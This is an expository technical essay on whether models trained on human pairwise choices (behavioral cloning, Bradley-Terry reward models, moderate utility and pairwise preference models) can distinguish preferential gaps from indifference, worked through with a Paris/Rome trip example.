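# Whether copying human choice frequencies can tell preferential gaps from indifference

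## Preferential gaps, indifference and what behavioral cloning copies

A person has a preferential gap between two options when they prefer neither but do not consider them equally good. This is also called incomparability or incompleteness of preference. Behavioral cloning trains a machine learning model on records of human choices so that it picks each option as often as people did. A person with a preferential gap and a person who is indifferent may both pick each of two options half the time, which raises the question of whether a model that copies these frequencies preserves any of the difference.

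The usual illustration of a gap is a child in a shop who cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except that it has a bell. The child still cannot decide between this bicycle and the pony, but when made to choose between the two bicycles, immediately takes the one with the bell. So the child values the bell. If the child had been indifferent between the plain bicycle and the pony, adding the bell should have been enough to make the child choose the bicycle over the pony.

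### From bundles of goods to Paris and Rome

The story predates the bicycle example. *Moderate Utility*, a paper by He and Natenzon on the theory of random choice, traces it to the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen's article "Threshold in Choice and the Theory of Demand" (*Econometrica*, 1958). In their account of his version, a consumer choosing between two bundles of goods, A and B, picks each half the time, because comparing them means weighing many commodities against one another. If a little is added to A and nothing is taken away, the consumer will always pick the improved bundle over the original. But He and Natenzon comment that it would be unreasonable to expect so small an addition to resolve all the difficulty of choosing between A and B.

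In a 1965 handbook chapter, Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes credited the same example to L. J. Savage, whose version has the child, the bicycle and the pony. Amos Tversky recast it in 1972 as a choice between a trip to Paris, the same trip with a small cash bonus, and a trip to Rome. His version is the most convenient of the three because hardly anyone doubts that a trip with extra money is better than the same trip without it.

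The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* put numbers on the trips, using a model that Tversky developed, elimination by aspects. In that model the chooser lights on one feature at random, with more important features more likely to come up, and drops every option that lacks it. Suppose Paris and Rome each have attractions worth 1,000 units that the other lacks, and the bonus is worth 1 unit. Features that both options share cannot separate them. Between Paris with the bonus and plain Paris, only the bonus is left to decide, and the better trip wins every time. Against Rome, the trip to Paris with the bonus wins with probability 1001/2001, a hair above one half. (The slides print .499, which must be a slip.)

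Georgescu-Roegen's own explanation was different. *Probabilising the consumer* (Lenfant, 2018), a history of such models, sets out its axioms. In 1936 Georgescu-Roegen had proposed describing a consumer by the probability of picking one thing over another when the same choice is repeated. By 1958 he assumed that the consumer always picks a bundle with more of something and less of nothing over the smaller one, however slight the difference. People can weigh, measure and count, so they need not rely on a feeling of greater satisfaction to tell which bundle is larger. He also assumed that the probability of picking a bundle over a fixed alternative changes smoothly as the bundle changes, except where the two are identical. The example follows from these two assumptions. Adding a spoonful of sugar to a bundle can raise the probability of picking it from one half to certainty if the alternative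 is the same bundle without the sugar, but only slightly if the alternative is something else altogether.

Georgescu-Roegen, however, defined "complete indifference" as a choice probability of exactly one half, and his theorems arrange all bundles in a single numerical order of indifference classes. By that definition, the child is completely indifferent between the bicycle and the pony. A philosopher who tells the story to illustrate a preferential gap would deny this. The two could agree on every choice the child makes and still disagree about whether those choices show indifference or a gap.

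### Preference, indifference, gap

The philosophical usage starts from a single relation, "at least as preferred as". Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, define a preferential gap between A and B as the case in which neither is at least as preferred as the other. On the standard definitions, the chooser is indifferent if each is at least as preferred as the other, and prefers A if A is at least as preferred as B but not the reverse.

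Their example is a choice between a career in law, which pays better, and one in poetry, which is more fulfilling. The person choosing has no precise rate at which to trade money against fulfilment. The considerations on each side don't settle the choice, but they are neither absent nor exactly balanced. Adding one dollar to the lawyer's salary slightly strengthens the financial case for law, yet the person may be no closer to a decision.

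The dollar is a sweetening, a small, clear improvement to one option. A+ is A with the sweetening. A chooser shows sweetening-insensitivity when they clearly prefer A+ to A but don't prefer A+ to B any more than they preferred A to B. Francis and Gustafsson note that the philosopher Joseph Raz called this insensitivity the "mark of incommensurability" in 1986.

The argument that it is a mark assumes that "at least as preferred as" is transitive, meaning that it carries over along a chain. Given that assumption, a chooser who is indifferent between A and B must prefer A+ to B, however small the sweetening. A+ is at least as preferred as A, and A is at least as preferred as B, so A+ is at least as preferred as B. If B were also at least as preferred as A+, then A, which is at least as preferred as B, would be at least as preferred as A+, and that contradicts the preference for A+ over A.

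This argument doesn't apply to a gap, because A is not at least as preferred as B. Transitivity still implies that B is not at least as preferred as A+, since B would then also be at least as preferred as A, and there would have been no gap. So the chooser either prefers A+ to B or has a gap between them as well. A large enough sweetening will usually produce a preference. Few people would go on hesitating between law and poetry if the lawyer's salary rose by ten million dollars. Insensitivity therefore always concerns a particular, mild improvement, and a sweetening that produces a preference does not prove that the chooser was indifferent.

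Some philosophers doubt that a rational person can have preferential gaps. Francis and Gustafsson themselves call it "far from clear" that incomplete preferences are rationally permissible. That dispute is about how people ought to choose. Whether choice records can reveal a gap is a separate question, which would arise even if every gap were irrational.

### Why one comparison cannot tell them apart

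All of these definitions concern what a person prefers, but an experiment records what a person picks. In a 1957 passage that Lenfant quotes, Donald Davidson, Suppes and Sidney Siegel describe a choice as a particular response at a particular time, and preference and indifference as dispositions that last over a span of time. The usual link between the two is the choice frequency, the share of trials on which the chooser picks a given option from a given pair.

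Suppose somebody picks A over B in half of all trials. An indifferent person who has to name one option might mentally toss a coin, and so might a person with a preferential gap. The economist Jacob Marschak faced a similar problem in the 1950s. Because an experimenter can force a subject to decide, he did not give indifference or incomparability a separate place in his model, and kept indifference only as a statement about probabilities. Lenfant reports as the main result that two causes of seemingly random choice can no longer be told apart. The subject may not know enough about the options to compare them, or may find them equally desirable. More trials of A against B would not help, because they would only measure the 50% frequency more precisely, and both explanations predict that frequency.

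Two more comparisons might help. Comparing A+ with A shows whether the chooser notices the sweetening and wants it. Without that check, it would mean little if A+ failed to pull ahead of B, since the child might not care for bells. Comparing A+ with B then tests whether the improvement affects the hard choice, with A against B as the baseline.

The figures in this example are invented. Let A be the trip to Paris, A+ the trip to Paris with a bonus, and B the trip to Rome. One chooser faces each pair many times. A second chooser is indifferent between Paris and Rome, and responds to the bonus as strongly as the first when comparing the two trips to Paris.

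| Comparison | Chooser who shows the mark of a gap | Indifferent chooser |
|---|---|---|
| A picked over B | 50% | 50% |
| A+ picked over A | 95% | 95% |
| A+ picked over B | 52% | 95% |

The 95% is below 100% because people who are tired or misread the screen sometimes pass up even a clear improvement. The 52% includes the nudge that Georgescu-Roegen expected. Strictly, "no more preferred" would mean 50%, but the 2-point difference hardly affects the contrast. For the first chooser, the bonus raises the choice frequency by 45 points against plain Paris and by 2 points against Rome.

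The last figure for the indifferent chooser comes from substitution. If Rome is worth exactly as much as plain Paris, then replacing plain Paris with Rome should leave the choice just as easy, so the frequency stays at 95%. This assumes that slips depend only on how good the two options are. If they also depend on how hard the options are to compare, an indifferent chooser might show a lower figure, which would weaken the contrast in the table.

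### How behavioral cloning works

Behavioral cloning starts from records that describe the options a person was offered and which one they picked. With 100 trials for each pair, the first chooser in the table might pick Paris over Rome 50 times, Paris with the bonus over plain Paris 95 times, and Paris with the bonus over Rome 52 times. In this plain form, the records don't show how long the person hesitated or whether they would rather have declined to choose.

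Behavioral cloning trains a policy, a rule that takes the description of a choice and returns a probability for each option. The policy is usually a neural network, whose output depends on many adjustable parameters. After training, a program can use the policy to act by drawing an option at random with those probabilities.

Training adjusts the policy's parameters to maximize the log-likelihood, which is the sum, over all records, of the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the option the person picked. A probability of 1 for that option contributes zero, the best possible value, and a probability close to 0 contributes a large negative number. A policy therefore scores poorly if it gives one option a probability near 1 when people often choose the other. On the 100 trials of Paris with the bonus against Rome, a policy that gives the Paris trip a probability of 0.52 scores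 about −69 in natural logarithms, while one that gives it 0.95, as would fit an indifferent chooser, scores about −146.

It remains to find the best value for a pair. Let f be the frequency with which people pick the first option, and p the probability that the policy gives it. The average log-likelihood per trial, and the condition for its maximum, are:

L(p) = f log p + (1 − f) log(1 − p)

L′(p) = f/p − (1 − f)/(1 − p) = 0, which holds only when p = f

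The slope is positive when p is below f and negative when p is above f, so L is highest only at p = f. This also holds when people always or never pick the option, since L is then highest at p = 1 or p = 0, respectively. With a finite number of trials, f is the share of recorded trials in which the option was picked, such as 52 out of 100. As the number of trials grows, that share converges to the chooser's true frequency if the chooser's habits don't change.

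The calculation treats one pair by itself, which is valid only if the policy is unrestricted, meaning that its probability for one pair doesn't limit its probabilities for the others. The log-likelihood is then a sum of separate terms, one for each pair, that can be maximized independently. Such a policy ends at 50%, 95% and 52% when trained on the first chooser and at 50%, 95% and 95% when trained on the indifferent chooser, so the two clones differ only on the third pair, as the two people did.

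The optimum depends only on the choice frequencies f, so two people with the same frequencies for the same pairs produce the same clone, whatever their reasons.

The policies that people train in practice are restricted. They use the same parameters for many pairs of options, and some have a form that ties the three frequencies together. A single-score model, for example, gives each option one number and derives every choice probability from the difference between two numbers. Policies are also trained on limited data. It is therefore an open question whether a cloned policy can reproduce the pattern of 50%, 95% and 52%. Even if a policy reproduces it perfectly, it is also an open question whether the pattern shows a preferential gap or only a choice that people find hard to make.

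## Theory: which fitted models can hold the pattern

A policy with a free probability for every pair of options can reproduce 50%, 95% and 52% exactly, but it cannot predict choices for a pair that is missing from the records. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, describe this as the weakness of models with one parameter per pair. Each estimate is the share of recorded contests between two options that one of them won, so it applies only to that pair. People who want predictions for other pairs therefore derive the probabilities from shared parameters, usually a score for each option.

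### One score per option

The most common single-score model puts the difference between two scores, s(i) and s(j), through the logistic curve:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(i) − s(j)))

Economists call this the logit model, psychologists Luce's model, and statisticians the Bradley-Terry model. In machine learning it is the softmax function applied to two scores. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess and collects more than twenty ways of arriving at it.

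One of those ways leads straight to the problem. The odds of picking i over j are the probability of picking i divided by the probability of picking j, and in this model the logarithm of the odds equals s(i) − s(j). Differences add up along a chain, so the log-odds do too:

log-odds(A+ over B) = log-odds(A+ over A) + log-odds(A over B)

A frequency of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, which have a logarithm of 0. A frequency of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, which have a logarithm of 2.94. The two logarithms sum to 2.94, so the model must give A+ a probability of 95% against B. A probability of 52% would require a sum of 0.08.

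Hamilton and colleagues also state the condition without logarithms, as the product rule. The product of the probabilities of choosing A+ over A, A over B and B over A+ must equal the product of the probabilities of the three opposite choices. For the chooser with the mark of a gap, the first product is 0.95 × 0.50 × 0.48 = 0.228 and the second is 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.52 = 0.013. The first is about 17 times the second, so the condition fails.

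Making all the choices sharper or noisier doesn't help. Many models do this by multiplying every score difference by a constant, but a zero difference between A and B stays zero, so A+ is still chosen exactly as often over B as over A.

A single-score model can match any two of the three frequencies, and those two determine its prediction for the third. If the records contain only A against B and A+ against B, the model fits them perfectly but predicts that people pick A+ over A just 52% of the time, as if the bonus barely mattered. If they contain only the two comparisons with A+, the model again fits perfectly but predicts that people pick A over B about 5% of the time. In both cases, the error would show up only when the model was tested on the missing pair.

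### Changing the shape of the errors

The logit model belongs to the family of random-utility models. In these models, the utility of option i is a fixed part u(i) plus a random error e(i), and the chooser picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. The logit model results if the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution. Independent draws from a normal distribution give the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which usually fits data about equally well, according to Hamilton and colleagues.

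A model with a different error distribution can't represent the gap either, as long as the errors are independent and identically distributed. Makhijani and Ugander prove a weaker result, that such models can't produce a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Extending their argument to the gap takes only one more step.

The chooser picks i over j when e(j) − e(i) is less than u(i) − u(j). Because all errors come from the same distribution independently, the difference between two errors has the same distribution for every pair, and that distribution is symmetric around zero. Call its cumulative distribution function F. Then, leaving exact ties aside:

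P(i over j) = F(u(i) − u(j)), with F(0) = 1/2

An option that wins at least half the time must have at least as high a fixed utility as its rival. If A+ wins at least half the time against A, and A wins at least half the time against B, then the utility difference between A+ and B is at least as large as the difference between A+ and A or between A and B. Since F never decreases, A+ must beat B at least as often as A+ beats A and at least as often as A beats B. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. In the example, A and B each win 50% of the time against each other, so their fixed utilities are equal. The utility difference between A+ and B is therefore the same as between A+ and A, so A+ must beat B 95% of the time, just as it beats A, whatever the shape of F.

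Moderate and weak stochastic transitivity have the same antecedent as the strong condition but require less. Suppose a chooser picks i over j in 60% of trials and j over k in 80%. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the chooser to pick i over k in at least 80% of trials, moderate in more than 60% (the smaller figure), and weak in at least 50%. If the chooser picks A+ over A in 95% of trials and A over B in 50%, the strong condition requires at least 95% for A+ over B, while any frequency above 50%, such as 52%, satisfies the moderate one.

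The failure extends beyond models with random errors. The most general single-score model, simple scalability, lets the probability be any function that rises with one option's score and falls with the other's. He and Natenzon cite a 1969 proof by Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo that this is equivalent to strong stochastic transitivity. A neural network that scores each option separately and then passes the two scores to a second, flexible network is still in this class if the second network's output rises with one score and falls with the other. The second network receives only the two scores, so it cannot recover what makes Paris and Rome hard to compare.

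### What maximum likelihood does with the conflict

A single-score model trained on all three comparisons can't match them all, so the best fit is a compromise. It is easy to work out by hand because, at the best fit, each option's expected number of wins equals the number it actually won. Butler and Whelan (2000) give this rule in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* and credit it to Stephen Fienberg.

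In an example with 100 choices for each pair, A+ wins 95 against A and 52 against B, for a total of 147. B wins 50 against A and 48 against A+, for a total of 98. A wins 50 against B and 5 against A+, for a total of 55. With B's score fixed at zero, the scores that reproduce these totals are about −0.64 for A and 0.73 for A+.

| Comparison | Recorded frequency | Single-score fit |
|---|---|---|
| A picked over B | 50% | 35% |
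| A+ picked over A | 95% | 80% |
| A+ picked over B | 52% | 67% |

The fitted frequencies for A+ sum to 147%, as they should, and those for A come to 35% plus 20%, or 55%. But the fit contains a preference for Rome over Paris that the chooser never showed. It scores plain Paris below Rome because one of the two options compared with Paris was the same trip with extra money, which the chooser almost always preferred. Rome was also compared with that option, but the chooser picked Rome nearly half the time because the comparison was hard.

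This fit has a log-likelihood of about −178, compared with −158 for a policy with three free probabilities. The difference of 20 is too large to be chance. A standard likelihood-ratio test doubles it to 40, and values above 3.8 are significant at the 5% level. The misfit is therefore easy to detect if someone fits both models and compares them. A model that stuck to 50%, 95% and 95% would do far worse, at −236, which is why training spreads the error over all three pairs.

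More data won't remove this misfit. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley-Terry training finds the single-score model closest to the true choice probabilities. The closest model is the one with the lowest Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over the pairs in proportion to how often each occurs in the data. Even with a million choices per pair, the fit would settle at the same 35%, 80% and 67%.

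The error takes another form if the researcher also offers Rome with the bonus, B+. Let the new trip mirror the Paris one: B+ beats B 95% of the time and A 52% of the time, and people split evenly between A+ and B+. There are now six pairs, again with 100 choices each. A and B have 103 wins apiece, and A+ and B+ have 197 apiece, so the fit gives A and B equal scores and raises both by the same amount for the bonus. If q is the fitted probability that a trip with the bonus beats one without it, the rule about wins requires

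100 × (q + q + 0.5) = 197, so q = 0.735

The fitted model predicts that a city with the bonus is chosen 73.5% of the time over either city without it. Someone who is indifferent between the cities and responds only partly to the money would choose at the same rates. That person would produce the same win totals, on average, as the person with the gap. Because the Bradley-Terry fit depends on the choices only through those totals, both people would have the same fitted model. The model no longer shows a false preference for Rome, but it doesn't show the gap either. Which options the researcher includes can therefore determine whether a single-score model turns a gap into a preference or into indifference, even if the chooser stays the same.

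### Giving each option its own noise

The proof for identical errors leaves open what happens if some options have noisier utilities than others. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets out a version of Thurstone's model of this kind, in which each option has its own mean u and its own standard deviation σ:

P(i over j) = Φ( (u(i) − u(j)) / √(σ(i)² + σ(j)²) )

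Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Such models are much less constrained than the ones above. Makhijani and Ugander illustrate this with Efron's dice, four nonstandard dice that can be arranged in a ring so that each beats the next two times out of three, even though every roll is independent.

With three options, giving each option its own noise level is enough to reproduce the gap. Suppose the bonus is worth 1 unit, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.43 for each of the two Paris trips and 20 for Rome. Rome and the Paris trip without the bonus have equal means, so each is chosen half the time. The Paris trip with the bonus is chosen 95% of the time over the one without it, but only 52% of the time over Rome, because Rome's noise is so much larger than the bonus.

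The difficulty lies in comparing Rome with Paris, but this solution attributes it to Rome alone. Adding Rome with a bonus shows the mistake, since people have no trouble choosing between the two Rome trips. Independent errors of any shape can't produce the six frequencies of the symmetric example. If on some occasion A+ has a lower utility than B, and B+ a lower one than A, then at least one bonus trip must have a lower utility than its own plain version. Otherwise A+ would be above A, A above B+, B+ above B, and B above A+, which is impossible. The two initial events involve different options, so if utilities are independent, they occur together with probability 0.48 × 0.48, or 23%. But at least one bonus trip loses to its plain version with a probability of only 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or just under 10%. This is a contradiction, because the two events can't occur together more often than a result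 that always accompanies them.

### Correlated errors and the moderate utility model

The remaining possibility is to let errors be correlated across options, which the definition of a random-utility model allows. Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues, in *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, define such a model as one in which utility depends on the option and on a random state of the world, and the chooser takes the best option in whatever state occurs. One state can therefore raise the utility of several options at once.

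Suppose that a chooser's mood adds ten units to either Paris or Rome on each occasion, with equal probability, and that the bonus is always worth one unit. The mood decides every choice between cities, with or without the bonus, so those frequencies are exactly 50%. In a choice between the two Paris trips the mood adds the same amount to both sides and cancels out, leaving the bonus to win every time. A few slips bring that 100% down to 95%. (The arithmetic would be the same if the ten units varied between people instead of occasions, and Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, shows how pooled choices can mislead for this reason.)

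Davis-Stober and colleagues correctly list the bicycle and the pony among the counterexamples to simple scalability. Random-utility models with independent errors can't reproduce the pattern either, but some other random-utility models can.

The moderate utility model, which the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976, states in one formula what correlated errors contribute:

P(i over j) = F( (u(i) − u(j)) / d(i, j) )

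Each option still has one utility, u. F is an increasing function with F(x) = 1 − F(−x), such as the logistic curve of the logit model. The new part is d(i, j), a distance between the options that grows as they become harder to compare. It must be zero only between an option and itself, be the same in both directions, and obey the triangle inequality, so going from i to k through j is never shorter than going directly. For a given difference in utility, a greater distance moves the probability closer to 50%.

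He and Natenzon prove that choice frequencies over a finite set of options fit this formula if and only if they satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity. One direction takes a single line. Let u(i) ≥ u(j) ≥ u(k). By the triangle inequality,

(u(i) − u(k)) / d(i, k) ≥ ((u(i) − u(j)) + (u(j) − u(k))) / (d(i, j) + d(j, k))

The fraction on the right is the sum of the numerators of the fractions for i over j and j over k, divided by the sum of their denominators. Such a fraction always lies between the original two, so i beats k at least as often as the smaller of the two frequencies. A similar argument excludes equality unless all three are equal. Conversely, He and Natenzon show how to construct utilities and distances from any frequencies that satisfy the condition.

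The figures for Paris and Rome come from the logistic curve for F, with equal utilities for the two cities and a bonus that adds 0.08. The distance between any Paris trip and any Rome trip is 1, and the distance between the two Paris trips is 0.027.

| Comparison | Utility difference / distance | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A picked over B | 0 / 1 = 0 | 50% |
| A+ picked over A | 0.08 / 0.027 ≈ 2.96 | 95% |
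| A+ picked over B | 0.08 / 1 = 0.08 | 52% |

The distances satisfy the triangle inequality, since the detour from Paris to Rome through the better Paris trip has length 1.027. Rome with a bonus can be added at a distance of 0.027 from plain Rome, and the model then reproduces all six frequencies of the symmetric example.

The values 0.08 and 0.027 are not unique, since multiplying every utility and every distance by ten would give the same probabilities. But by another result of He and Natenzon, in any moderate utility model that reproduces the frequencies, A and B have equal utilities, A+ has a higher one, and A+ is closer to A than to B. The utilities alone therefore match those of an indifferent chooser, and only the distances contain information about the gap.

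Two well-known random-utility models are special cases. In covariance probit, the utilities follow a joint normal distribution and may be correlated. The distance between two options is the standard deviation of the difference between their utilities. If every utility has the same variance and those of Paris and Rome are uncorrelated, the example requires a correlation of about 0.999 between the utilities of the two Paris trips. Nested logit sorts options into groups, called nests, and gives each nest a parameter λ between 0 and 1. The distance between two options is λ if they share a nest and 1 otherwise. A nested logit model with the Paris trips in one nest and λ = 0.027 reproduces the table above.

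The moderate utility model can't reproduce the textbook gap, in which the bonus makes no difference at all against Rome. In that pattern, the chooser picks A over B half the time and B over A+ half the time, but picks A over A+ only 5% of the time. This violates even weak stochastic transitivity. The chooser with the ten-unit moods produces exactly this pattern, and so fits a random-utility model but not a moderate utility model. He and Natenzon show that some moderate utility models are not random-utility models either, so neither class contains the other. The failure to reproduce the exact gap hardly matters in practice, because a moderate utility model can bring the frequency as close to 50% as anyone likes, and no finite set of choices could distinguish that from exactly 50%.

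He and Natenzon arrange the main classes by the condition that each places on choice frequencies, and the example can be read against their list. (The first three rows also assume that no probability is exactly 0 or 1.)

| Model | Probability of i over j | Condition | 50%, 95%, 52%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | logistic curve of u(i) − u(j) | product rule | no |
| Fechnerian utility | F(u(i) − u(j)) | no cycles among the frequencies of different pairs | no |
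| Simple scalability | F(u(i), u(j)) | strong stochastic transitivity | no |
| Moderate utility | F((u(i) − u(j)) / d(i, j)) | moderate stochastic transitivity | yes |
| Weak utility | as above, without the triangle inequality | weak stochastic transitivity | yes |

The extra freedom makes new pairs harder to predict. It can be measured by counting the ways a condition allows the frequencies of all pairs to be ordered from highest to lowest. With three options, the moderate condition allows two thirds of the orders that the weak one allows. With four options it allows less than a quarter, and with five less than a seventeenth. The moderate condition therefore still rules out a great deal, though the strong condition rules out far more. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that strong stochastic transitivity alone is enough to estimate a whole table of pairwise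 probabilities from limited data, with an error that shrinks as the number of options grows. Under the moderate or weak condition alone, no method can guarantee a meaningful estimate. A model that must represent gaps and also predict new pairs therefore needs further information about which options are hard to compare, such as descriptions of the options.

### A policy that reads both options

Behavioral cloning can supply that information, because the policy's input describes the whole choice. A network that takes both descriptions together can detect whether they name the same city. If they do, it can multiply the difference in attractiveness by 37, which is 1 divided by 0.027, and if they don't, it can leave the difference unchanged. The result is the moderate utility model in the table. The network may not learn this rule, but even a small one with a hidden layer can represent it, and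 doing so will raise the log-likelihood.

Most such networks end in a softmax, but the softmax did not cause the earlier model's failure. It turns two scores into two probabilities, and it can produce any pair of positive probabilities that sum to 1. The problem arises when the network computes each option's score without access to the other option, because plain Paris then has the same score in every comparison. If the score for Paris can change when the alternative changes from Rome to Paris with a bonus, the log-odds no longer have to add.

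Whether a cloned policy can hold the pattern depends on where its network combines the two options. If the policy scores each option separately and then only subtracts one score from the other, it is a single-score model, regardless of its size. A policy that processes both options together can fit any choice frequencies that a table with one entry per pair can, and unlike the table, it can generalize to pairs outside the data.

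### Reward models

Language models also often learn from human choices through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model, usually a language model that outputs a single number, learns to score responses so that the scores account for the picks. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the assumption behind this method, which is that there is a reward function whose differences, put through the logistic curve, give the annotators' choice probabilities. This is the Bradley-Terry model, applied to responses instead of trips. Because the reward model reads the prompt with only one response at a time, the collapse follows here too.

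A more capable reward model doesn't avoid this problem. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's excess loss into two parts. One part comes from responses that the model's internal representation doesn't distinguish, and it shrinks as the representation gets richer. The other comes from comparisons that no single score can fit together, and it can grow, because responses that were lumped together become separate options with their own comparisons. For example, a reward model that doesn't represent the bonus gives both Paris trips the same score, while a richer model separates them and so runs into the conflict between 95% and 52%.

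Dong and colleagues test for that conflict by adding up the log-odds around a triple of options. A single score per option can fit the triple only if the sum is zero. Their example of a failure is a voting cycle in which each option beats the next by two to one, which gives a sum of 3 log 2, or 2.08. For the preferential gap, the log-odds of A+ over A, A over B and B over A+ sum to 2.94 + 0 − 0.08 = 2.86. This is further from zero than the cycle's sum, even though A+ beats both A and B and the choices therefore contain no cycle. Criticism of Bradley-Terry rewards usually focuses on cycles, but checking a dataset only for cycles would miss this case.

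Dong and colleagues extend the result to direct preference optimization, a method that skips the reward model and trains the language model on the annotators' choices. The method derives an implicit reward from the probability that the language model gives to each response, and compares two responses by subtracting one reward from the other. It therefore still assigns each response one number for a given prompt. The result would not apply to a model that receives both responses in one prompt and learns to predict which one the annotator picked.

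Reward learning also uses the fitted numbers differently from cloning. A clone chooses each option with its fitted probability, while a policy trained only to maximize reward always chooses the option with the highest score. If such a policy were trained on the scores from the three-option fit, it would always choose Rome over Paris, though the person it learned from chose Rome half the time. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the original language model, which makes the policy's choices less extreme. If the original model favored neither city and the penalty had a weight of 1, the policy would pick Paris 35% of the time, as in the fit. A weaker penalty would make it pick Rome more often. Even if the reward model gave A and B equal scores, a pure maximizer would always choose A+ over B, whereas the clone would do so only 52% of the time.

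### Preference models without a single score

Some researchers have dropped the single score, mainly to represent cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one such design, the General Preference Model, which computes a score s(i, j) for each pair of options. The only requirement is that swapping the options reverses the sign, so s(i, j) = −s(j, i). The Blade-Chest model, which Makhijani and Ugander review, gives each option two lists of numbers, one for attack and one for defence, and compares each option's attack with the other's defence.

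Models of this kind can also represent the preferential gap. Suppose each option has two coordinates, x and y, and the score for i against j is y(i)x(j) − x(i)y(j), which changes sign when i and j are swapped. If A is at (1, 0), B at (0.027, 0) and A+ at (0, 2.94), the score is 0 for A against B, 2.94 for A+ against A and 0.08 for A+ against B. The logistic function converts these scores to choice probabilities of 50%, 95% and 52%. Two coordinates are not enough once B+ is added, but four are.

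Without a single score to maximize, training needs a different goal. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* points to Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two policies and looks for a policy that no other beats more than half the time. If the options are A, B and A+, that policy always picks A+, because A+ beats B by 52 to 48 and A by far more. A pairwise preference model can therefore represent the preferential gap while the policy trained on it always makes the same choice.

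### The objection to scalar utilities

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the broader criticism that no reward or utility function can represent a preferential gap, because such a function gives each option one number, and any two numbers are either equal or unequal. This is correct as a claim about the relation "at least as preferred as", and it doesn't depend on how people choose. It also applies to the moderate utility model, where Paris and Rome have the same utility.

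A model with scalar utilities can keep the pattern in the choices, depending on how it converts utilities to probabilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find that the most common rule in work on AI alignment is Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of a choice proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. This is the softmax, and for it their criticism holds for choices as well as for preferences. They mention random-utility models as an alternative account of noisy choice but don't connect them to preferential gaps. With correlated errors, such a model keeps scalar utilities and still reproduces 50%, 95% and 52%.

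One replacement they suggest is a reward with several components, one for each kind of value. Law might score 1 for pay and 0 for fulfilment, and poetry the reverse. A raise then makes law better than it was on pay and no worse on fulfilment, but neither career beats the other on both, so the representation contains the gap. To determine how often a person picks law, the model also needs a choice rule. For example, the person might draw a weight for pay at random between 0 and 1, give the remainder to fulfilment, and take the career with the higher weighted sum. Law then wins half the time. A raise that adds 0.083 to its pay component lifts that to 52%, and law with the raise always beats law without it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses random weights in a similar way to argue that a fully rational person may look less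 than rational when an experimenter forces a choice between incomparable options.

Once the weights are drawn, each career has a single utility for that occasion, so this is a random-utility model with correlated errors. On forced choices, a model with several components and one with scalar utilities can therefore make identical predictions. Their predictions differ only if people may give some answer besides picking a career. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) treats "incomparable" as a separate response and proposes learning a function from the differences on each component to the probability of every response. It also notes that existing methods in practice discard "incomparable" answers.

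## Theory: what the pattern shows once it is recorded

A policy that processes both options together can reproduce 50%, 95% and 52%. A researcher who has those frequencies may want to infer whether the people who made the choices had a preferential gap. The most direct test is in Ok and Tserenjigmid's *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (2022). They ask when a person's varying choices from the same menu could come from one fixed preference, and they consider three ways this might happen. The person may be indifferent between the best options, may be unable to compare them, or may know which is best but occasionally try another.

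### Indifference and lack of strict preference

Write P(x, S) for the probability that a person picks x from the menu S. Ok and Tserenjigmid call choices "induced by indifference" if some complete and transitive preference, meaning one without gaps, satisfies this condition for every menu:

P(x, S) > 0 exactly when x is at least as preferred as every option in S

Such a person picks only the best options but may divide the picks among them in any proportion. Choices from pairs are enough to recover the preference. If the person always picks x over y, they prefer x, and if they sometimes pick each, they are indifferent.

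Choices are "induced by lack of strict preference" if a transitive preference, possibly with gaps, satisfies a weaker condition:

P(x, S) > 0 exactly when the person prefers nothing in S to x

Someone who sometimes picks Paris and sometimes Rome prefers neither, but could either be indifferent or have a gap. To distinguish the two, Ok and Tserenjigmid add a rule that Kfir Eliaz and Ok had proposed in *Indifference or indecisiveness?* (2006). If a person is indifferent between A and B, then for every third option C, they must prefer C to A exactly when they prefer C to B, and prefer A to C exactly when they prefer B to C. If this fails for any C, and the person prefers neither A nor B, they have a gap.

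A sweetened option can serve as C. If a person prefers A+ to A but not to B, then A and B compare differently with A+, so by the Eliaz-Ok rule the person has a gap between A and B. Ok and Tserenjigmid give the example of adding a small amount of money to one option. If Paris and Rome are the only options, though, there is no third option to compare them with, and anyone who sometimes picks each counts as indifferent by default. Oddly, adding the trip with the bonus can change the verdict to a gap, although nothing about Paris, Rome or the person has changed.

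Their Example 3.2(c) has the same structure as the story about the trips. A person picks Rome over plain Paris half the time, Rome over Paris with the bonus half the time, and Paris with the bonus over plain Paris every time. Offered all three, the person picks Rome half the time, Paris with the bonus half the time, and plain Paris never. If these choices came from indifference, the person would be indifferent between Rome and each Paris trip, and therefore, by transitivity, between the two Paris trips. But they always take the one with the bonus, which proves that indifference between best options can't be the whole explanation. Ok and Tserenjigmid find it "much more reasonable" to suppose that the person can't compare Rome with either Paris trip. That interpretation fits the choices, but they don't prove it.

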